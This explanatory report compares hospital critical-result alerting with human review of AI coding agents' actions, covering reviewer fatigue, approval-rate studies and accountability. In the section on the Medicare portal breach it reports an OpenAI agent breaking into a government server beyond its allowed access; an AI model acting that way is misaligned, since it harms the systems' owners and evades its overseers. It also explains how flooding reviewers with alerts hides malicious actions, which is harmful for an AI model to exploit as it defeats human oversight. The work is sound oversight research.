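### Overload and habituation

People may ignore alerts because they have too many to sort through, or because they have seen one alert so often that they no longer notice it. Sending fewer alerts would ease the first problem, and redesigning familiar alerts might help with the second.

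Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied records of how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no difference.

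There was no sign of habituation, as acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over the following months. Other alerts may behave differently. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If the 30% figure holds at every volume, adding reminders beyond three per visit would lower the total number that clinicians act on. With n reminders per visit, the number accepted is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. The median clinician in the study received 3.2.

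That calculation goes beyond the evidence, because the study compared different clinicians instead of changing the number of reminders each one received. Clinicians with more reminders may have had sicker patients and better reasons to decline, although the result remained after adjustment for patients' other illnesses. Declining a reminder can also be the right decision. Still, the study suggests that an extra alert takes time to read and may also make people less likely to act on the others.

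### Emory's revision of 2007

Technologists in Emory's two core laboratories were making about 1,500 critical calls a week, mostly because the laboratories' limits were cautious. Lusky reports that to reduce the number, Fantz's team first counted calls by test. Eight tests produced 93% of them: potassium, glucose, white cells, haemoglobin, haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells), platelets, calcium and troponin. The team could concentrate on those eight and leave the rest of the list alone. Alerts in medical software can be just as concentrated. At one health organisation, 25 alerts made up 90% of the interruptions, and work on those 25 cut the weekly total from 7,250 to 4,400.

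Fantz's team then compared Emory's limits with those in two national surveys and at six academic centres, and took its proposals to the hospital's medical practice committee. The changes took six months and were complete by June 2007.

| Test | Old limit | New limit | Surveys and peers | Calls a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin (g per 100 mL) | 8.1 | 6.6 | 6.3 to 7.0 | 202 to 33 |
| Low haematocrit (%) | 25 | 20 | 18 to 20 | Over 320 fewer |
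| Low platelets (billion per litre) | 50 | 25 | 26 to 37 | 134 to 42 |
| Low white cells (billion per litre) | 2.5 | 2.0 | – | 117 to 65 |
| Low calcium (mg per 100 mL) | 7.0 | 6.6 | – | 64 to 22 |
| Glucose, low and high (mg per 100 mL) | 50 and 400 | 45 and 450 | – | 78 to 51 |
| Low potassium (mmol/L) | 3.0 | 3.0 (laboratory proposed 2.7) | 2.7 to 2.8 | No change |

Together with the higher troponin limit, these changes removed more than 820 calls a week, over half the total. Haemoglobin and haematocrit accounted for nearly 60% of the reduction. They measure almost the same thing, so one anaemic patient could appear on the list twice. The project saved the work of almost two full-time technologists, or about six minutes for each call removed. *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital* gives a similar figure of four to six minutes for calls about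 hospital patients.

The committee refused to lower the potassium limit from 3.0, even though the surveys and all the peer averages supported a lower one. Emory had many outpatients, and the committee feared missing people with a potassium of 2.7 or 2.8. Nobody is watching an outpatient at home, so the call matters more. The committee could perhaps have kept 3.0 for outpatients and used 2.7 on the wards, just as some hospitals have separate outpatient and inpatient limits for platelets.

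The comparison with other hospitals led only to looser limits. Emory called about white cell counts above 50 billion per litre, while the limit averaged 44 at its peers and was 37 and 30 in the two surveys. Emory should have considered calling about more of these patients, by the same reasoning that led it to lower the haemoglobin limit, but it left the white cell limit unchanged. People who revise a list because of complaints about too many calls are likely to overlook limits that produce too few.

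Lusky reports that clinicians were pleased to have less to document. Occasionally one complained, such as a doctor who saw a potassium of 6, slightly below the limit for a call, and asked why nobody had called. Fantz replied that the laboratory has to set the limit somewhere, and that doctors still receive the results they no longer get calls about.

### The missing safety check

The outcomes of patients with a haemoglobin between 6.6 and 8.1 are unknown. Emory had stopped calling about 169 such results a week, so a few months of data would have been enough to compare treatment times before and after the change. The two studies it was planning in 2008 were instead about its rule on repeat results and an on-screen warning for doctors about to discharge a patient with dangerous results.

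Another hospital shortened its list even faster. After reports of safety incidents, a team that included a hospital doctor, a pathologist and nursing leaders asked ten respected specialists to review every entry. They did so in a one-hour meeting and settled the details by email. The number of critical results fell by about half, which saved the equivalent of 1.8 technicians' work. The hospital was still monitoring safety when it described the project, and staff had reported no related harm.

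An absence of reported harm is weak evidence that the new limits are safe, because nothing in a patient's chart shows that the old rules would have triggered a call. Emory's changes removed about 43,000 calls a year. If one in 2,000 of those calls would have prevented serious harm, the new limits would have harmed about 21 patients a year across three hospitals, and their doctors would probably have blamed the illness. To find such cases, someone has to sample results that fell between the old and new limits and read what happened to those patients afterward.

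Neither hospital measured whether staff responded better to the remaining calls, although that is the main safety argument for a shorter list. The size of the improvement matters. Suppose staff deal properly with a share a of real dangers when the list is long and a larger share b when it is short, and the short list still includes a share k of the dangers. The short list protects more patients only if

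k × b > a, or k > a / b

If staff handled 95% of dangerous results properly before the change and 97% after it, the new list would have to keep 98% of the dangerous results for staff to properly handle as many as before. If they handled 50% before and 80% after, it would need to keep only 63%. So a hospital whose staff already respond well has to be much more careful about what it drops. It may still want to shorten the list to save technologists' time, but that is a separate benefit from missing fewer dangerous results.

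### Repeat results for a known condition

Emory's software found about 3,000 critical results a week, twice the number of calls the laboratory made. Except for potassium and glucose, the laboratory called only about a patient's first critical result and did not call about later ones until the patient had had a normal result. One survey suggested that only 11% of hospitals had such a rule.

Repeats also made up 52% of critical results at the Zhejiang hospital. Its laboratory recorded 30,400 critical results in 2010, but would have recorded 14,444 if it had counted each test only once for each patient. White cell counts repeated most, with an average of 3.19 critical results for each affected patient. The haematology ward had a separate limit for platelets but not for white cells, so patients with known blood diseases kept triggering the alert.

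Fantz argued that many repeats come from intensive care patients whom staff are already watching closely, and that constant calls make it harder to recognise patients in new danger. Nathan Spell, Emory's chief quality officer, was not convinced. A young leukaemia patient may tolerate a very low haemoglobin that has been low for weeks. In someone who had surgery yesterday, the same level may be a sign of internal bleeding, and a further drop after the first call means the treatment isn't working. Spell preferred to call about every critical result but was willing to be proved wrong, and he asked for the study of the rule's effect on patients.

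The Zhejiang data gives Spell some support. Among patients with one critical potassium result, 4.5% died, compared with 20.2% of those with four or more. For platelets the figures were 3.3% and 9.9%. Patients with repeats are therefore not a safe group to ignore, though the data doesn't show that repeat calls save lives, since sicker patients have more blood tests and more bad results. The time between repeats also matters, because the median gap for most tests was longer than eight hours and the nurse who took the first call would often have gone home.

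Ancker and colleagues' finding that people respond less to repeated reminders seems to favour Fantz, but a repeated reminder that a vaccine is still due contains almost no new information. A second haemoglobin result is a new measurement, and if doctors have given a transfusion since the first, even an unchanged result is informative.

Hospitals can also make exceptions for particular patients. A patient whose kidneys have failed may have results every day that would alarm a doctor who didn't know the case, and some laboratories were calling the same physician about such results several times a day. Joint Commission's *Test Results* (2016), guidance from the body that accredits American hospitals, allows different limits for a patient or a diagnosis if the hospital defines them objectively and everyone involved in reporting knows about them. A note that says "Dr Lee doesn't want calls about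 this patient" would meet neither condition. An exception also needs an end date because the patient's situation may change, as it would if Spell's leukaemia patient had surgery next week.

Together, these arguments support a rule that suppresses a repeat alert only while the same person is on duty, the result is no worse and the patient's circumstances haven't changed. A similar rule would suit an agent that finds the same disk nearly full every ten minutes. The software can update the existing alert without notifying anyone, and interrupt someone again if the disk fills faster than expected, a new engineer comes on duty or the repair hasn't worked by the expected time. An exception for harmless errors on a test server should name the server and the error, and lapse if the server starts handling real customers.

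### Measuring over several years

Most list revisions are single projects, and people can drift back to old habits once a project ends. *Assessment monitoring of laboratory critical values* (Wagar, Stankovic and colleagues, 2007) followed 180 laboratories in Q-Tracks, a monitoring programme run by the College of American Pathologists. Between 2001 and 2004, each laboratory submitted figures for two to 16 quarters, using the same definition of a successful notification. The longer a laboratory took part, the fewer critical results it left without a documented notification, for both inpatients and outpatients.

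Laboratories did better with hospital patients if they barred clerks from taking calls and required a call even for patients whose results were repeatedly critical. The second finding goes against the idea that dropping repeat calls helps staff handle the rest. But Wagar and colleagues suggest that such policies may just be signs of an institution that cares about quality, so the finding doesn't settle the argument between Fantz and Spell.

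The programme had no comparison group either, and reporting may have been improving everywhere in those years. Documentation can also improve without any change in treatment. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a process is less likely to slip with regular measurement, which takes little effort to copy. A team that runs agents could count the same few things every quarter and keep the definitions fixed when the alert rules change.

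### How often people approve agents' requests

There is now good data on how people respond when agents send them too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts at 97%, up from 93%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they were willing to refuse some things. But a plan is easier to read than a command, and users may reject one because they prefer a different design, not because they see a danger.

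Many users have also turned prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them, and about half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic tested what people do with a dangerous one. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

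Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is evidence of declining attention, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The low starting rate is more worrying. Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands before they had time to tire, so showing them fewer prompts would not have fixed most of the problem.

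The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. But their results show how much the value of an alert can depend on the reviewer. In the earlier example, where a miss is 50 times as bad as an alert, an alert is worth sending when the risk is above about 12% if the reviewer catches 17% of dangers, but only above 40% if the reviewer catches 5%.

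Developers' own accounts are only slightly more favourable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Almost half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is sensible if the prompt makes clear what the action will do.

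*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to help even a careful reader, for example by showing a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does.

Care in one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others.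 This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear about more problems and to approve more requests.

Approvals are therefore a poor guide to which alerts a team can drop. If users have approved a certain command 500 times, the command may be safe, or the users may have stopped reading the alerts. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that training a model on approvals could reinforce the effects of poor oversight.

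### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, asking them about every action could be less safe than asking about some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with 125 actions a coding agent might take. Many are hard to judge, such as installing a software package, and some are dangerous commands disguised as harmless ones. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

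Language models playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, then labelled the same actions. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87, so they differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. Real people might agree more or less than these models did.

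A language model gave each action a risk score, and software escalated those above a threshold. Turan counted a false alarm as a loss of 1 and the worst kind of miss as a loss of 50. If the reviewer made no mistakes, escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss, because the scores did not separate dangerous actions from safe ones well enough.

Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the software never escalated them or because the reviewer missed them.

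| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds. But the best policy for the reviewer with a capacity of 25 still sent 80 actions, more than three times what that person could review reliably. With scores this poor, sending fewer would have let more dangerous actions through unseen than the tired reviewer missed. With better scores, the software could send fewer.

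Turan assumed the shape, slope and lowest point of the fatigue curve rather than fitting them to measurements of people, and the result follows almost directly from those choices. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the 125, the curve alone implies that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 misses about 52% of them, close to the 57% in the table. A reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything. The model shows that too much escalation can be harmful if people tire in roughly this way, but a team can't use it to decide how many alerts to send.

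Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, which supports the direction of the curve, but they started at about 17% rather than Turan's 100%. Under the break-even rule for shorter lists, their figures of 5% and 17% imply that reviewers would catch more dangerous requests with a shorter queue as long as it kept at least 29% of those requests. That is easy to achieve, but reviewers would still miss 83% even if the shorter queue kept every dangerous request. For reviewers like these, a clearer prompt or an automatic block would help more than a shorter queue.

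An attacker can also raise alert volume deliberately. In Turan's simulation, when the software escalated most routine actions, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the tired reviewer 40% of the time.

### A procedure for revising an agent's alerts

A team that wants fewer alerts needs a log of everything its agents did, including the actions that raised no alert. The log should record each action's risk score, the rule that applied, the reviewer's decision and the outcome. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so the rest could not check what a new rule would have missed.

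Suppose a company's agents raise 1,000 alerts a week, and the team finds in the log that 400 come from one rule about writing files outside the project folder. Most of these files go to a temporary folder that the agents clean up afterwards. The team proposes to stop alerting on writes to that folder.

Before changing anything, the team can replay the last four weeks under the new rule, much as Northwell did with its stored results, to see how many alerts it would drop, perhaps 1,400 of 4,000. The team also needs to run the rule on every known dangerous action, however old, because four weeks may not contain any. Anthropic did something similar when it compared two versions of its automatic checker on the same past actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that adding a slower second look cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous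 actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A replay of only ordinary traffic would not have shown the rise in missed dangerous actions. The 17% comes from just 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The team should then compare the old and new rules on the cases where they differ. People who weren't involved in the proposal can judge a random sample of the 1,400 dropped alerts, with time to examine the evidence and without seeing the original reviewer's decision. If they find no danger in 150 alerts, the true rate is probably below 2%, the threshold in the example where a miss does 50 times as much harm as an alert. If they catch only half of the dangers, the same result only shows that the rate is probably below 4%, so the team should mix in some known dangerous cases to measure how many they catch. The team should also look for rules that are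 too loose. Emory found some when it compared itself with other hospitals, but didn't change them in its revision.

Sampling can't justify dropping some kinds of alert. If a miss would be 5,000 times as bad as an alert, the team would need about 15,000 harmless cases in a row to show that the risk was low enough, and it has only 1,400. If an action could destroy the company's only backup, the team would do better to keep the alert or block the action altogether.

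When the team makes the change, it can apply the new rule to a random half of its agents and keep the old rule for the rest. This separates the effect of the rule from everything else that changes that month. Hospitals can rarely do this with a critical list, but it is easy with software. The team can then compare how many dangers each half let through and how quickly people responded to the remaining alerts. It should record the date, the reason and the old setting so that somebody can reverse the change in minutes.

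After the change, reviewers should keep reading a small sample of actions that raised no alert. Part of the sample should come from just below the threshold, where mistakes are most likely, and part from all the other actions, in case the monitor misses a whole type of danger. Reading twenty actions a week adds up to about 1,000 a year. This uses attention that the revision was meant to save, so the team should count it in the reviewers' workload. If the sample turns up a dangerous action that the old rule would have caught, the team should restore the old rule first and then search the log for similar actions.

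## Who is accountable when an alert goes unread

Suppose a laboratory phones in a dangerous result, a nurse reads it back correctly, and the patient dies untreated. Whether anyone is to blame depends on what each person had to do and whether they had the means to do it. In hospitals, the laboratory has to notify someone and record the notification, the clinician has to act on the result, and the institution has to set the policy and measure whether people follow it.

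### Duties in a hospital

In the United States, a federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1291(g), requires a laboratory to "immediately alert" whoever requested a test, and anyone else responsible for using the result, if the result suggests imminent danger to life. The regulation sets no limit in minutes. It still calls these results "panic or alert values", although critics persuaded Lundberg's team to drop the word "panic" decades ago.

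Other parts of the regulations make the laboratory director answerable for the process. The laboratory's manual must list its panic values, and the director must approve, sign and date every procedure before staff use it, according to the eCFR. The laboratory must also keep assessing how well its reporting works and correct any problems. In laboratories that run complex tests, a director who delegates duties remains responsible for making sure they are done properly.

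The institution's duty comes mainly from accreditation. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require a hospital to define its critical results in writing, specify who reports them to whom and how quickly, and evaluate whether the reports are on time. This requirement has been numbered NPG.01.02.01 since January 2026. It was previously NPSG.02.03.01, and the new set of goals added no requirements, according to OR Manager (2025). Accredited laboratories still use the old number, as the Joint Commission's *2026 Laboratory National Patient Safety Goals* (2026) shows. NPSG.02.03.01 is easy to confuse with NPG.02.03.01, the hospital requirement on safety culture.

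ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, is more specific about failed calls. NATA's *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023), a summary by Australia's accreditation body, lists what a laboratory must record: the date and time, the person responsible, the person notified, the result, the check that the listener heard it correctly, and any difficulty getting through. The laboratory also needs an escalation procedure for when it can't reach a responsible person.

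People who order tests have to be reachable as well. The Irish health service's guidance, *communication of laboratory results likely to require urgent action*, suggests that laboratories consider refusing to serve anyone who can't provide a way to receive critical results whenever the laboratory is operating. Under the same guidance, proof that someone viewed a result electronically can often replace a further call. That is a weak test, since clinicians in Houston had opened most of the alerts that nobody followed up.

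These requirements don't oblige the laboratory to confirm that the patient was treated. The clinician's duty to act comes from professional standards and the law of negligence. A laboratory and a hospital can therefore meet all of the requirements while the patient goes untreated.

In the 1969 case, the laboratory had no duty to telephone, and the ward staff missed the result. The hospital had also failed in its duty, because it had no policy for dangerous results. Lundberg's list and procedure filled that gap.

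### The veterans' deadline for telling patients

Under deadlines the US veterans' health system set in 2015, whoever orders a test, or someone acting for them, must tell the patient within seven days about an abnormal result that requires action, and within 14 days about a result that is normal or requires no action. They can do this in conversation, by secure message or by letter.

*Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients* (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022) analysed the first full year of measurements, from October 2018 to September 2019. Reviewers searched patients' charts for evidence that somebody had communicated each of 20,156 randomly chosen results, covering eight kinds of test at all 141 facilities. Clinicians met the deadline for 70.8% of abnormal results and 80.4% of normal ones. The shorter deadline for results that required action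 may explain part of this gap. About 18% of all results had no documented communication within 30 days.

The charts may omit some conversations, but patients' accounts were similar. In a separate survey of 213,464 patients, 69.8% said their clinician's office always followed up with their results and 8.2% said it never did. The correlation between facilities' chart and survey scores was only 0.30, so a facility could look good in its charts while many of its patients were still waiting for their results.

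The study has no figures from before the rule, so it can't show whether the deadline helped, but it does show large differences between facilities under the same rule. The worst met the deadline for 45.5% of abnormal results and the best for 93.9%. Differences that large probably have local causes, such as staffing or how the clinic divides its work, and disciplining individual clinicians would leave those causes in place.

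Telling a patient about a result also doesn't ensure that anyone follows it up. Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, used software to search veterans' records from 2006 to 2019 for six kinds of abnormal result that can point to cancer. Depending on the test, an average of 25% to 56% of these results appeared to lack timely follow-up. The true shares are probably lower, because earlier checks found that only 56% to 82% of the software's flags were correct. During those years the veterans' health system spent about $2 billion reorganising primary care into teams, but follow-up improved only briefly.

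### Sending results directly to patients

A patient who can see an abnormal result can ask why nobody has called. US federal regulations let laboratories give patients their completed reports on request, and the 21st Century Cures Act requires the release of test results to patients, as Meyer and colleagues note. A patient is a good backup in some ways, because they have only their own results to watch and a strong reason to care about them.

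This safeguard suits slow dangers much better than fast ones. The man in Los Angeles was in a coma and could not have read his glucose result, but a patient with a suspicious scan has weeks to notice that no appointment has arrived.

The main objection to sending results directly to patients is that people may learn alone, perhaps late at night, that they have a serious disease. Under ISO 15189, laboratory management should make sure results with serious implications, such as some genetic tests, don't reach patients without an opportunity for counselling. A hospital could hold these results for a few days so that a doctor can call first. The hold needs a fixed end date, because if the doctor forgets to call, the patient finds out only when the hold ends.

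Patients may also misunderstand a result or never open it. Those who are very ill, read poorly or have no internet access are the least able to use this safeguard, and they include some of the patients who most likely need it.

Clinicians might also become less careful if they expect patients to catch their mistakes. Suppose clinicians miss 7% of abnormal results and patients notice half of those, so that the share everyone misses falls to 3.5%. If clinicians then relax and miss 14%, that share returns to 7%. A hospital can watch for this by counting how often follow-up began only because a patient called. Meyer and colleagues also argue that hospitals still need to monitor the communication of abnormal results when patients can see them directly.

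For an AI agent, the counterpart of the patient is anyone the agent's action could harm. If an agent is about to delete a customer's records, the company can notify the customer as well as its own reviewer, since the customer may know that the records are the only copy. Direct notice has drawbacks here too, because a message about an unpatched security flaw could help an attacker if it reaches the wrong person.

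### Dividing the duties for an agent

An agent or a monitor can detect a danger and send an alert, as a laboratory does, but software can't be held accountable for a failure. A person has to be accountable for it, much as a laboratory director is accountable for duties that staff perform. Responsibility might be divided like this.

| Role | Duty | Hospital counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build an agent that people can monitor and stop, and disclose its known failures | The analyser's manufacturer |
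| Deploying organisation | Set the alert policy, provide enough reviewers, give them authority and measure the results | The hospital and the laboratory director |
| Named owner | Get the danger dealt with by the deadline or hand the alert to someone who accepts it | The doctor responsible for the patient |
| Reviewer | Judge the evidence and report when there is too little evidence or time | The clinician who takes the call |

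One person may be both owner and reviewer, and one company may be both developer and deployer. The records still need a separate entry for each role, because a reviewer can judge an alert correctly and the owner can then fail to act on it.

Legal liability is less clear. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether the person who gave permission had the right to. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a person or company, which gives them a reason to stress this gap, but the gap is easy to see in practice. For example, a log may show that an agent's account could delete payment records without showing that anyone with authority over those records had approved that access.

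Early cases suggest that a company can't pass the blame to its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, an American court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, acted as an agent of the employers using it. So a supplier may share liability with its customers. Blycha and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the deployer of an AI agent should be liable even if it wasn't careless.

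### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes part of this division compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties usually wouldn't apply to an agent that tidies a company's servers.

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In the summary by Mitchell and colleagues, those people must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and intervene, override or reverse what it does. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, give them the support they need, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A company that appoints a reviewer who isn't allowed to stop the system has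 therefore failed in its own duty, whatever the reviewer does.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules leave largely open whether an overseer can realistically follow them at each decision. A person may be trained and authorized to override an agent but have hundreds of its actions to review in an hour.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should confirm which date applies to their system before making plans.

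### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server, and the government did not learn of it until September. Documents later tabled in parliament are detailed enough to trace who was responsible for what. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

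No alert seems to have reached a person at the time. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after a separate incident in July at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken | Who had the duty |
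|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, to monitor its agent |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI, to notify |
| From the email to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia, to watch its inbox |
| From the first reading to confirming the fault | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, to act |

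The email went unread for a day and a half, less than 2% of the time between the breach and the first reading. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, but even if it had checked every minute, it would have learned of the breach almost 12 weeks late. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

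According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, allows a preliminary report as long as a final one always follows. OpenAI could likewise have sent three sentences in August naming the server and the fault, then provided the details in September.

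The delay mattered even if the agent did no lasting damage. The fault was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September, so anyone else who found it during those 12 weeks could have used it.

The choice of channel made things slightly worse. Services Australia's cybersecurity centre operates around the clock, but the email went to an inbox that nobody was watching at 2.42 a.m. OpenAI could have looked for an on-duty contact, and the agency could have made one easier to find.

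Services Australia was also slow after reading the email. Staff began assessing it on a Friday afternoon but didn't start the first validation until Monday. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 11 days after reading the email. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived. These delays were failures of the receiving institution, and a faster warning from OpenAI would not have prevented them.

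OpenAI's failures were larger than the delay by whoever was supposed to read the inbox. OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards work where nobody would notice a break-in, then waited at least four weeks to tell the server's owner. The inbox reader's delay is the easiest to see, but that person followed a daily schedule that the agency had set.

A court may soon consider how much monitoring a developer owes the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court has not yet tested that claim.

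### Blaming the reviewer

If a log shows only that "the operations team" approved a deletion, nobody can ask the reviewer what they saw or why they agreed, and a reviewer who never reads anything faces no consequences. Putting a name on every approval addresses both problems, and it also stops two people from each assuming the other will handle an alert. Careful reviewers benefit too, because the log shows the dangerous requests they refused.

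But naming a responsible person can also let an organisation blame that person for its own decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that almost all of the burden now falls on users. Those users are often trying to finish their own work at the same time. If a manager halves the number of reviewers and one of those remaining misses an alert, the reviewer will always appear in the log, but the manager may never appear there.

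How much a miss reveals about a reviewer depends on how often careful people miss the same thing. Suppose that 10% of reviewers are careless. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. If careful reviewers miss 86% under those conditions and careless ones miss everything, the probability that a reviewer who misses a danger was careless is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.86) ≈ 0.11

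or 11%, barely more than the 10% we started with. Now suppose that the prompts are clear and there is time to read them, so that careful reviewers miss 5% and careless ones 60%. The probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

or 57%. The same mistake is much stronger evidence of carelessness when the job is possible to do well. A company that wants to hold reviewers responsible therefore has to give them workable conditions first.

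The threat of blame may make reviewers try harder when lack of effort is the problem. But a reviewer who can't judge the requests in the time available can easily stay out of trouble by refusing almost everything or hiding mistakes. Refusing requests has little consequence for the reviewer, even if it brings the company's work to a halt, and hiding mistakes stops the company from learning that its alerts are unclear.

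Accountability should depend on a reviewer's authority as much as on their workload. A reviewer who may only recommend a decision shouldn't answer for it. British Columbia claims that reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case wanted to call the police and managers refused. If that is true, the managers would be responsible.

A reviewer who recognises a danger and approves it anyway is responsible, whatever the workload. A reviewer who can't keep up should report the overload instead of clicking through the queue, but it is only fair to expect this if reporting is safe and somebody will respond. The Joint Commission similarly requires hospital leaders to let staff report system or process failures without risk of retaliation. It adds that hospitals can still hold people accountable for negligence.

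### Records that tell carelessness from overload

Suppose two reviewers at different companies each open a request to delete a customer's only payment records and approve it two seconds later. An ordinary log would show only a name, a time and the word "approved" for each. A fuller record could look like this.

| Record | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in an eight-hour shift | 12 | 240, or one every two minutes |
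| Text on the screen | "Delete live payment records, no backup" | "Clean up old files" |
| Supporting evidence | One click away, unopened | Not provided |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Only with a manager's agreement |
| Colleagues' results on similar test requests | Caught 9 of 10 | Caught 2 of 10 |
| Earlier complaints about the workload | None | Two, both unanswered |

The first reviewer was probably careless. Almost anyone working in the second reviewer's system would have made the same mistake, so the company should start with the people who designed that system. The time each reviewer spent on the request doesn't distinguish the two cases, even though it is the easiest thing to measure.

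The colleagues' results are probably the most useful row, because they show what a typical person could do with the same screen and workload. Reliable results require enough test requests, and the requests have to arrive during ordinary shifts. If reviewers take the tests on a quiet morning, knowing they are being watched, the job will look easier than it is.

Laboratories already keep some of these records. Under ISO 15189, when software selects results for a person to check, the laboratory should be able to retrieve, as appropriate, the times of selection and review and the reviewer's identity. The requirement to record difficulties in reaching someone is just as useful because it preserves evidence that the process failed before anyone made a mistake.

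The records should also show who created the conditions in which an alert went unread. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to specify who may set, change or switch off the alarms on medical equipment. For an agent, the equivalent is a dated record of who chose each alert threshold, who decided how many reviewers to employ, and who answered the reviewers' complaints. It should include the name of whoever approved the rule that sent the second reviewer 240 alerts.

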